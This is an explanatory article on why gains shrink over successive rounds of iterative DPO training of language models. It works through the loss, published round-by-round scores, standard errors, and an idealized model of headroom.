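# Diminishing Returns over Successive Rounds of Iterative Preference Optimization

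## What happens in a round of iterative preference optimization?

Iterative preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model writes an answer by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) after another from the probabilities it assigns. Developers usually train the model on a large body of text and then fine-tune it on example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, before they begin preference optimization. Preference optimization takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model's probabilities towards the better one. In the iterative form, the updated model then writes new answers, a labeler compares them, and training resumes. One such cycle is a round, which many papers call an iteration.

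In many published runs, most of the improvement comes in the first two or three rounds, and then scores level off or fall. Each proposed cause of this pattern involves a particular step of the loop.

### One round, step by step

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), Pang, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. The model is old, but the training loop is easy to follow.

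1. They drew the prompts: about 7,500 training problems, the same ones in every round.
2. The current model, known as the policy, wrote 30 solutions to each problem. The sampling temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each token, was 0.8 in the first two rounds. They raised it to 1.3 for the third and fourth, hoping that enough wrong solutions would still turn up.
3. A program compared each final answer with the known one and gave the solution a 1 or a 0. It did not check the reasoning.
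4. They paired right solutions with wrong ones, ten pairs to a problem. The dataset's own human-written solution joined the right ones, so that no problem lacked a winner, and they dropped problems without a wrong solution. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round.
5. They trained the policy on these pairs for up to 5,000 steps, using 1,000 held-out problems to choose the stopping point.
6. The resulting model replaced the policy, and the next round began with its answers.

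A prompt is usable only if its sampled answers include at least one good and one bad. With right-or-wrong labels, a prompt that the policy always solves or always fails gives no pair. With graded scores, a common rule is to pair the best answer with the worst. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this with four answers per prompt, scored from 0 to 5, and discarded ties.

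The amount of training in a round varies. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 pairs in their first round of preference training and 6,942 in the next, a small fraction of what Pang and colleagues used. The third round in one paper may therefore involve far more optimization than the third round in another.

### The DPO loss

Most of these runs train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one preference pair the loss is

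$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes the whole answer $y$ given $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the model the round starts from. The log ratio $\Delta(y)$ is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write $y$, and negative when it is less likely. The coefficient $\beta$ is positive, the logarithms are natural, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs.

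The formula comes from an older objective, which is to maximize a reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model (a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved). Rafailov and colleagues start from its known solution, which multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability that a labeler picks $y_w$ over $y_l$ is $\sigma$ of this difference. Under that assumption, fitting the policy to the labels gives the loss above, so the training step itself needs no separate reward model.

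Suppose the prompt is a math problem and $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives the right solution a log-probability of −40 and the wrong one −38, so the wrong one is more likely. Both numbers are far below zero because any particular long answer is very improbable. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = -\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$.

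After some training, the right solution has a log-probability of −36 and the wrong one has −44. The policy is now about 55 times more likely than the reference model to write the right solution and about 400 times less likely to write the wrong one. The log ratios are +4 and −6, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1, and the loss has dropped to 0.313. The pair also contributes less to the gradient, because its weight is now $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, down from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ at the start. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute little to the gradient.

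With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would make the argument of $\sigma$ equal to 5, so the loss would be under 0.01 and the pair would add almost nothing to the gradient. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, because the loss flattens out after a smaller shift.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If the right solution fell to −42 and the wrong one to −50, the loss would again be 0.313, although the policy had become less likely to write the right solution. Pang and colleagues saw the probability of chosen answers fall in this way under plain DPO. They added a second term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer, and after one round accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 61.8% for DPO alone. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried the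 extra term on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found no benefit, but the chosen answers in their setting had not lost much probability to begin with.

In iterative training, the policy from one round typically becomes the reference model for the next, written as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t+1)} = \pi_t$ in *TPMM-DPO* (2026). Both log ratios then return to zero, so every new pair starts at a loss of 0.693 regardless of earlier progress. The coefficient $\beta$ restrains movement only within a round, so it does not keep the policy near the model that started the first round.

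### Why train in rounds at all

Rafailov and colleagues outlined a single pass that samples pairs from the reference model, labels them, and trains the policy on them. The pairs stay fixed while the policy changes during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the mismatch as a distribution shift, because training uses answers from the reference model but the policy works from its own answers in use. A pair that contrasts two mistakes the policy no longer makes is of little use for correcting it, and the policy's current mistakes do not appear in any pair. Fresh sampling supplies on-policy pairs, which come from the current policy or a recent version of it.

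The clearest evidence that the source of the answers matters comes from *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used the same loss, a close relative of DPO, in both arms and varied only the sampling. One arm trained on answers from a fixed dataset, and the other on answers sampled from the current policy. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the policy trained on its own samples generally won more comparisons on all four datasets, and its peak win rate was higher. Its samples were labeled by a model trained on the same preference data that the other arm used directly, so extra human labels can't explain the difference.

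Pang and colleagues found that new pairs from the updated policy improved accuracy more than additional pairs from the old one. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round brought accuracy to 74.8%, while splitting training over two rounds brought it to 78.0%.

The answers used for training don't have to come from the very latest version of the model. Lanchantin and colleagues compared updating the model that writes the answers every step, every 10 steps, every 100 steps, or never. On Math500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 47.4% before training and 53.7% after training on answers from the starting model only. It reached 58.9% with updates every 100 steps and 58.7% with updates every step.

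*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a loop of the same form, which samples two answers, labels them, applies DPO and repeats. The argument depends on coverage, roughly how well the policy's samples represent the answers that the ideal policy would give. If the batch is large enough, each update improves coverage, so the next batch carries more information. The proof assumes a simplified policy and a labeler that follows the true preferences exactly, and real runs satisfy neither assumption.

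Some recent work questions whether on-policy sampling fully explains the benefit of iterating. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) points out that when the labeler is itself a model fitted to the original preference data, relabeling new samples cannot add information about what people prefer. It finds that a separate preference model fits preference probabilities better, and suggests that passing on this knowledge could narrow the gap between offline and iterative alignment. The objection is weaker for math problems with known answers, where each check adds outside information. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) emphasizes diverse candidate answers in an early stage of alignment, before fine-tuning on preferences. There is still a case for running multiple rounds, but both points make it less safe to assume that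 newer preference pairs are better.

### What changes between rounds, and what stays

The labeler is whatever decides which answer is better, and four kinds recur.

- Human annotators read two answers and mark the one they prefer, sometimes with a grade for how strongly.
- A reward model is a network, trained on earlier comparisons, that gives each answer a number.
- A language-model judge is a general model that follows written grading instructions; in the work of Yuan and colleagues the policy judged its own answers.
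- An automatic check compares the result with a known answer or runs it against tests.

In three well-known runs from 2024, teams carried out the same loop in very different ways. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the third, in which Meta's Llama 3 models went through six rounds.

| Run | Prompts | Labeler of the pairs | Pairs used in a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | same problems throughout | automatic check | newest only |
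| Yuan and colleagues | new ones each round | the current policy as judge | newest only |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | harder as the model improves | human annotators | latest batches |

Other parts of the loop can change too. Each round may start training from the last policy's weights or from an earlier model, and the reference model may be updated with the policy or stay fixed. A round may also reuse older pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes mixing a new on-policy batch into existing datasets to save on labeling. In the Llama 3 run, DPO used recent batches, but the reward model that picked answers for supervised fine-tuning trained on all the preference data collected so far. The loss and its settings often stay the same across rounds. All three runs in the table used $\beta = 0.1$.

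### Scores, gains and plateaus

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. With one attempt per question it is also called pass@1. The share of problems with at least one success in $k$ attempts is pass@k, and the two can lie far apart: in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues reported 28.8% for the programming model Codex with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k they drew $n$ answers to each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged

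$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

over the problems. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. A rise in pass@1 with no rise in pass@k means that the policy has become more reliable on problems it could already solve now and then.

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so papers report a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a baseline. The usual benchmark is AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. A model that equals the baseline scores 50%. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a win rate of 83.1% for a DPO-trained model with one version of GPT-4 as judge and 62.8% for the same model with another, so win rates are comparable only when the judge is the same.

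Judges also tend to favor long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, they fit a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then set the length term to zero. This changed the two win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction is partial, however. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% as its length instructions changed, and a round of training can also change answer length.

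The gain of a round is the change in a held-out score from the previous round, in percentage points. For example, a move from 73.1% to 78.0% is a gain of 4.9 points. A plateau is a gain that cannot be distinguished from zero, and a regression is a negative gain larger in magnitude than the measurement error. Identifying either one requires the standard error of the difference between the two scores. If the scores are independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

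Results from Lanchantin and colleagues show how large the uncertainty in scores can be. On Math500, two of their models scored 58.9% and 57.2%, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points. The 1.7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.6, so if the models had come from successive rounds, the drop would count as a plateau. On AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems, single scores had standard errors of 4 to 7 points, so even a 6-point change is inconclusive. These standard errors reflect only repeated sampling of answers from one trained model. They set a lower limit on the real uncertainty because repeating the same round of training would add more variation.

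## How do gains change from round to round?

The best-known series of round-by-round scores date from 2024 and come from older models, such as Llama 2 70B. Runs from 2025 and 2026 use newer models and a wider range of tasks. In most of these series, the largest gains come in the first two rounds. After that, some runs flatten, some fall, and one group keeps improving up to the fourth or fifth round. Because the tests and scales differ, it is more useful to compare gains within each run.

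### The series of 2024

Pang and colleagues raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 81.6% in four rounds. The gains were 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points, so two-thirds of the improvement came from the first round. Sampling 32 answers and taking the most common one gave higher scores, but the last round still added only 0.5 points, from 88.2% to 88.7%. They interpret the shrinking gains as a sign of an upper limit on learning, especially because they reused the same training problems. They did not repeat the run with new problems, so the effect of reusing problems remains a conjecture.

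The same team ran three rounds on ARC-Challenge, a test of multiple-choice science questions, and three on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gains were 7.0, 1.4 and 0.5 points on ARC-Challenge, and 5.2, 2.2 and 0.9 on MATH. However, the amount of training varied between rounds. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then to 5,000, because the policy stopped giving any wrong answers to many questions. Pang and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature for the third round of both runs. These changes may explain part of the decline in gains.

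In the self-rewarding run of Yuan and colleagues, the gains hardly shrank. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.94% after supervised fine-tuning, which they count as the first of three iterations. It rose by 5.44 points to 15.38% in the first round of preference optimization and by 5.06 points to 20.44% in the second. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length, and the average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length over the two rounds, so some of the gain may reflect length.

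Other scores for the same models moved in the opposite direction. Accuracy fell from 35.5% to 33.1% and then 31.9% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and from 60.3% to 59.3% and then 57.7% on GSM8K. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their training prompts had little to do with such tests.

Among the 2024 series, gains fall most clearly in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Its method, DICE, labels answers using the reward implicit in a DPO-trained policy, which is $\beta$ times the log ratio to the reference model. In each round, the policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, with prompts drawn from the same fixed set. Chen and colleagues scored the answers with this reward, subtracted a penalty for length, and paired the best answer with the worst. They mixed in some of the original preference data and trained for 300 steps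 on 9,600 pairs.

Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model had both gone through one round of DPO on outside preference data before the iterative rounds began. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose for two rounds and fell in the third. Zephyr started at 12.69% and scored 19.03%, 20.71% and 14.02% after successive rounds. Llama 3 started at 18.20% and scored 25.08%, 27.55% and 20.61%. For both models, the drop in the third round was larger than the gain in the second, but the final score was still above the starting point.

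For comparison, Chen and colleagues also had the starting model grade the answers using written instructions, as in the self-rewarding method. With Llama 3, the win rate rose to 21.80% in the second round and fell to 16.86% in the third. With Zephyr, it peaked at 15.36% in the first round, then fell to 14.14% and 13.95% in the next two. The implicit reward alone therefore does not explain the third-round drop.

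The round at which gains stop depends on where the count begins. Chen and colleagues note that SPPO, a self-play method also published in 2024, and the self-rewarding method both showed improvement only up to three iterations. They treat those three iterations as equivalent to their own two, since their models had already received one round of DPO. That comparison fits the self-rewarding run poorly, because its first iteration was supervised fine-tuning. If the initial DPO training counts as a round, the DICE models got worse in their fourth round of preference optimization, while Yuan and colleagues stopped after their second. A claim that methods of this kind stall "at round three" therefore groups together models with different amounts of earlier training.

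### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran three rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on problems from the MATH training set. Their labeler was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. In every round they retrained it on solutions from the current policy, with steps annotated by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. The average score on four math tests rose from 56.7% to 62.7%, then 64.0%, then 65.8%, which are gains of 6.0, 1.3 and 1.8 points. The third round appears to have brought a larger gain than the second.

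This small increase comes almost entirely from one test. On Minerva-Math, which has 272 questions, the score rose from 28.7% to 34.2% in the third round, a net gain of 15 questions. On the other three tests, the average gains in successive rounds were 6.0, 1.0 and 0.6 points, so they shrank in the usual way even though the labeler was updated alongside the policy.

In a second experiment, Tu and colleagues ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with about 8,000 problems. They labeled responses using a rule that checks the final answer, and raised the sampling temperature over the run. The final model, DPO-VP, averaged 48.2% on five tests. Three models that other groups had trained from the same base, two with reinforcement learning and one with iterative DPO, averaged 48.8%, 47.7% and 47.0%. Six rounds with a reliable labeler can therefore produce a competitive model, but little can be inferred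 from its final score about the size of the late gains.

*TPMM-DPO* proposes a change to the reference model and compares it with a baseline of ordinary iterative DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. The first round used an existing preference dataset. After that, a reward model labeled the policy's own answers. By default, 10% of the labels were flipped at random to imitate annotation mistakes. The baseline's length-controlled win rate fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. In a separate comparison with the fine-tuned starting model, the baseline won 56.8%, 61.5% and 59.7% of the time over the three rounds. On prompts from a different dataset, it won 57.4% in the second round and 51.1% in the third.

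The same experiment without flipped labels gave 58.2%, 62.0% and 63.9%. Measured from the starting model's 50%, the gains were 8.2, 3.8 and 1.9 points, with no fall. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rate peaked at 55.4% in the second round and returned to 53.2% in the third. Label noise was the only intended difference between these runs, which makes this one of the few series in which a third-round drop has an identified contributor. It also shows that gains can shrink without added noise. (The proposed merged reference model kept improving through the third round at the 10% setting.)

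In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to rewriting mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. They trained a 7B model separately for three goals: fewer proof steps (length), more independent subproofs (modularity), and fewer named lemmas (dependencies). Lean checked that each rewrite was valid, and a program measured the improvement. Each round used the same pool of training theorems and mixed in answers from earlier rounds. The test score is the average improvement per theorem when the model has 16 attempts, so a length score of 0.330 means the model saved about a third of a step per proof.

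Before training, Ahuja and colleagues added a scaffold, which is extra context in the prompt such as intermediate proof states and relevant lemmas. This alone raised the length score from 0.118 to 0.236, so the first training gain should be measured from the scaffolded model. The length score then rose to 0.265, 0.318 and 0.330 before falling to 0.299. Modularity rose from 0.007 to 0.062, 0.134 and 0.143, then fell to 0.096. Dependencies rose from 0.056 to 0.137 and 0.206, then fell to 0.165.

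For length and modularity, the second round brought a larger gain than the first. This may be because the untrained model rarely produced an improved proof, especially for modularity, which would leave the first round with few good examples. When the starting policy is weak at the task, the large early gains can thus start in the second round instead of the first.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) reports the longest-lasting improvement. They trained a model to reconstruct a short text from an activation, the vector of internal numbers that another language model produces while reading that text. In each round, the model being trained wrote eight reconstructions per input. Qwen3-32B, an open model, answered questions from each reconstruction and graded the answers, and a rule added credit for matching names and numbers. Zhao and colleagues ran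 up to six rounds and used a validation set to choose which round to report.

In all five configurations with a reported late result, the chosen round was the fourth or fifth. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen3-4B model writing the text, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 38.9% to 47.2% after one round and 62.4% after four. Across the five configurations, the first round accounted for only 35% to 44% of the total improvement, but that was still about 1.6 to 3 times as much as the average later round.

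The text itself became more repetitive in the Qwen3-4B configuration just described. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% before DPO to 10.8% after one round and 36.6% after four. Qwen3-32B both assigned the training rewards and graded the test outputs, so the scores are not an independent check on quality. The run is therefore stronger evidence that a measured score can keep rising past round three than that the reconstructions kept improving.

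### The scores side by side

The table gives scores in percent and gains in percentage points, except for the three Lean rows, which give average improvement per theorem. The starting point is the model before the first round reported in the series.

| Run and measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 | +17.5, +4.9, +3.1, +0.5 |
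| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – | +7.0, +1.4, +0.5 |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – | +5.2, +2.2, +0.9 |
| Yuan and colleagues, raw win rate | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | – | – | +5.44, +5.06 |
| DICE (Chen and colleagues), Zephyr, length-controlled win rate | 12.69 | 19.03 | 20.71 | 14.02 | – | +6.34, +1.68, −6.69 |
| DICE (Chen and colleagues), Llama 3, length-controlled win rate | 18.20 | 25.08 | 27.55 | 20.61 | – | +6.88, +2.47, −6.94 |
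| Tu and colleagues, four math tests | 56.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 65.8 | – | +6.0, +1.3, +1.8 |
| *TPMM-DPO* baseline, 10% of labels flipped, win rate | 50.0 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | – | +6.8, +4.7, −1.8 |
| *TPMM-DPO* baseline, no flipped labels, win rate | 50.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | – | +8.2, +3.8, +1.9 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, length | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 | +0.029, +0.053, +0.012, −0.031 |
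| Ahuja and colleagues, modularity | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 | +0.055, +0.072, +0.009, −0.047 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, dependencies | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – | +0.081, +0.069, −0.041 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 activations, Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 47.2 | – | – | 62.4 | +8.3, then +15.2 over three rounds |

### The sampling error of a late gain

Many late gains are small enough that the choice of test questions could produce them. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 81% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. If two such scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, three times the fourth-round gain of 0.5 points.

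The fourth round raised the score from 81.1% to 81.6%, which is a net gain of six correct answers, from 1,070 to 1,076.

The calculation above is too cautious in one respect, because both models answered the same problems. Suppose the newer model solves $b$ problems that the older one missed and misses $c$ problems that the older one solved. All other problems cancel, and when the gain is small

$$\text{gain} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

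If two policies each scored near 81% and their results were independent, they would differ on about 400 of the 1,319 problems. Successive policies should differ on far fewer, since one starts from the other's weights. If 53 problems were newly solved and 47 newly missed, the gain would still be six problems, but the standard error would be about 0.8 points. A paired comparison has a smaller standard error because it removes the variation that comes from some test sets being easier than others for both models.

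Even so, pairing does not make the fourth-round gain of six problems convincing. For that gain to equal two standard errors, fewer than ten problems could have changed outcome in total, which is hard to believe after a full round of training. The third round, by contrast, had a net gain of 41 problems, or 3.1 points, which is about two standard errors even when the scores are treated as independent. A paired analysis would probably make that gain clearer, but it would require a list of the problems each model solved, which papers seldom print.

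For AlpacaEval 2, with 805 prompts, the same formula gives an upper limit on the standard error of a raw win rate, because the judge's preferences lie between 0 and 1. This limit is only a rough guide for length-corrected win rates. The third-round falls in the two DICE runs, at 6.7 and 6.9 points, are more than three standard errors. The second-round gains, at 1.7 and 2.5 points, are about one, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the falls.

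The Lean results need more careful reading because an average improvement can depend on a few proofs. The percentages of improved theorems that Ahuja and colleagues report for successive rounds are all consistent with a test set of 321 theorems, although a few of their percentages for other models are not. If the test set is that size, the fall in the length score from 0.330 to 0.299 amounts to ten proof steps in total, which a single long proof could account for. But the share of theorems with a shorter proof rose from 12.1% to 13.1%.

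Modularity shows a broader decline. The share of theorems with an improved proof fell from 11.8% (38 theorems) to 6.5% (21) in the fourth round, a drop of a little over two standard errors if the scores are independent. For dependencies, the share fell from 10.6% to 6.9% in the third round, a drop of about 1.7 standard errors under the same assumption.

### Single runs, chosen checkpoints and early stops

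Standard errors of this kind leave out the variation between repeated training runs, where a different random seed changes the sampled answers and the order of the pairs. Pang and colleagues report one trained model for each round, as do Chen and colleagues. *TPMM-DPO* gives ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 points for some of its own method's win rates, but none for the baseline whose win rate falls. An unlucky seed in one round can also affect later rounds, because each round starts from the previous round's weights and samples its training answers from them.

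The DICE drop was almost the same size on two starting models, which makes it less likely to be an accident and partly makes up for the lack of repeated seeds. Both runs could still share a problem with their settings. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ in the first round and kept it for the later ones, and they trained for 300 steps every time, but settings that suit a first round may be too aggressive for a third.

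How a team chooses checkpoints (saved versions of the model) also affects the shape of the series. Pang and colleagues used held-out problems to select the best stopping point within each round. Yuan and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used a separate judge to compare successive ones. If a round begins to harm the model, these procedures can keep a version from before much damage has occurred, so the series is more likely to flatten than to fall. The series that end in a drop are from Chen and colleagues, who used a fixed number of steps, and from the *TPMM-DPO* baseline and the Lean runs, which made one pass over the data. The runs differ in too many other ways for this to be a test, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating plateaus and regressions as separate phenomena.

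Reporting the best round introduces a further bias. Suppose four rounds produce equally good models, and each model's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the four scores will on average be about 1 point too high. The round after a peak caused by chance will tend to look like a decline. Choosing the round on validation data and reporting a separate test score, as Zhao and colleagues did, reduces this bias.

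The Lean runs have a related problem. Ahuja and colleagues continued each run until its validation score fell, so each series stops at its first apparent decline, whether the cause is real deterioration or noise, and any later recovery would be missed. The fact that all three Lean series end below their peaks is therefore weaker evidence of deterioration than it seems.

Stopping at round two or three can also hide how gains eventually change. Chen and colleagues report DICE's gains in the first two rounds in their main results and its third-round decline in an appendix. Without the appendix, DICE would appear to improve steadily, as would the length and modularity series if they ended at round three. The self-rewarding series has no third preference round, so it provides no evidence on whether gains stall there.

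### Which runs plateau and which regress

If a regression must be at least two standard errors, the clearest cases are the third rounds of both DICE runs. The judge-labeled Llama 3 run that Chen and colleagues used for comparison also meets this threshold, falling 4.9 points. So does the *TPMM-DPO* baseline on prompts from the other dataset, where it falls 6.3 points with a standard error of about 2.2 points from 1,000 test prompts. With the same number of prompts, its length-controlled fall of 5.3 points would also meet the threshold, but the 1.8-point fall in its main win rate would not. Among the Lean runs, modularity probably regresses, subject to the stopping rule.

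Pang and colleagues' GSM8K series plateaus in its fourth round, and their ARC-Challenge and MATH series plateau by the third. On ARC-Challenge, even the second-round gain of 1.4 points is about one standard error if the scores are treated as independent. The judge-labeled Zephyr run is flat after its first round. The fourth-round change in proof length and the third-round change in dependencies also count as plateaus under the definition, although the change in dependencies is close to the threshold for a fall.

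Tu and colleagues' results are borderline. The third-round gain of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.5 if the scores are independent, so on its own it looks like a plateau. But the second and third rounds together added 3.1 points, about two standard errors. When the tests are small, a slow improvement can look like a plateau at every step. Similarly, the last gain of the *TPMM-DPO* baseline without flipped labels, 1.9 points, is too small to confirm on 1,000 prompts.

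The main scores neither plateaued nor fell in the self-rewarding run or in the activation runs of Zhao and colleagues. But the self-rewarding run ended after two preference rounds, and the activation runs rewarded text that became increasingly repetitive, so neither gives much reason to expect healthy progress over many rounds. The activation runs do show that measured scores don't always stop rising after the third round.

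None of these classifications identifies a cause. Ahuja and colleagues describe their late results as "saturation rather than instability". They argue that the model had already learned the most common and productive ways to rewrite a proof, so later rounds offered fewer new improvements and more noisy examples. They retuned the learning rate and several data thresholds for each round, which gives their explanation some support because it makes a badly chosen setting less likely to be the cause. However, the per-round results do not include a count of new kinds of rewrite, or a run with fresh theorems and the rest of the loop unchanged. The same four scores could come from a policy that had exhausted its theorems or from one damaged by accumulated poor pairs.

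## Would gains shrink even if nothing went wrong?

Gains would eventually have to shrink, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Even a loop with a perfect labeler and perfect training would use up its headroom, the distance between the current score and the highest score the policy could reach. A simple model shows how fast this would happen and which patterns in real runs need another explanation.

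### The ideal update

An ideal round finds the exact optimum of the objective behind DPO. For each prompt $x$, it replaces the current policy $\pi_t$ with the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The known solution reweights the old policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

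Solving this for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof in slightly different notation.

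Now repeat the update with the same reward, using each new policy as the next reference model. Every round multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with $\beta/T$ in place of $\beta$ gives the same result, so in the ideal model, repeated rounds achieve nothing that one round with a smaller $\beta$ could not.

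The equivalence requires a fixed reward, a starting policy that gives every relevant answer some probability, and training that finds the exact optimum. Real loops don't fully meet any of these conditions. The reward changes whenever the policy judges its own answers or the developers retrain the labeler.

Coverage fails in practice because each round uses a limited number of samples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on a fixed batch of scored answers. If a correct answer has probability $p$, then $N$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, and further training on the same batch cannot recover it. With 30 samples and $p = 0.01$, the chance of a miss is 74%. If training on other problems raised $p$ to 0.07, the chance of a miss in the next round would be about 11%. The exact model leaves out this reason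 to train in rounds. In the paper's single runs with Qwen models, training on one batch saturated, and drawing new samples brought further gains.

Exact optimization is just as unrealistic. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means the labeler prefers the better answer only 73% of the time. With an automatic check, the correct answer wins every time, which would require an infinite reward difference. Optimizing DPO exactly would then move all the probability to correct answers in the first round, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real training stops long before that, so in the examples below $\beta$ stands for the effective size of a round's update and is not comparable with the 0.1 that many runs use.

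### One good answer and one bad answer

Take a prompt with one good answer, with reward 1 and starting probability 0.2, and one bad answer with reward 0. An ideal round multiplies the odds of the good answer by $a = e^{1/\beta}$. In terms of probability, as Shu and colleagues write it for right-or-wrong rewards,

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{a\,p_t}{1 + (a-1)\,p_t}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $a$ is about 7.4. Over three rounds, the odds go from 0.25 to 1.85, 13.6 and 101, so the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.65, 0.93 and 0.99. The gains shrink from 0.45 to 0.28 and then 0.06, even though the labeler, the samples and the reward are just as good in the third round as in the first.

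| Ideal loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.5$, start at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.99 | – | +0.45, +0.28, +0.06 |
| $\beta = 1$, start at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.93 | +0.20, +0.24, +0.19, +0.10 |
| $\beta = 0.5$, half the prompts start at 0.5 and half at 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.87 | +0.19, +0.07, +0.13, +0.23 |

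With $\beta = 1$, the same path takes twice as many rounds, and the gain is larger in the second round than in the first, as in two of the Lean proof-rewriting series.

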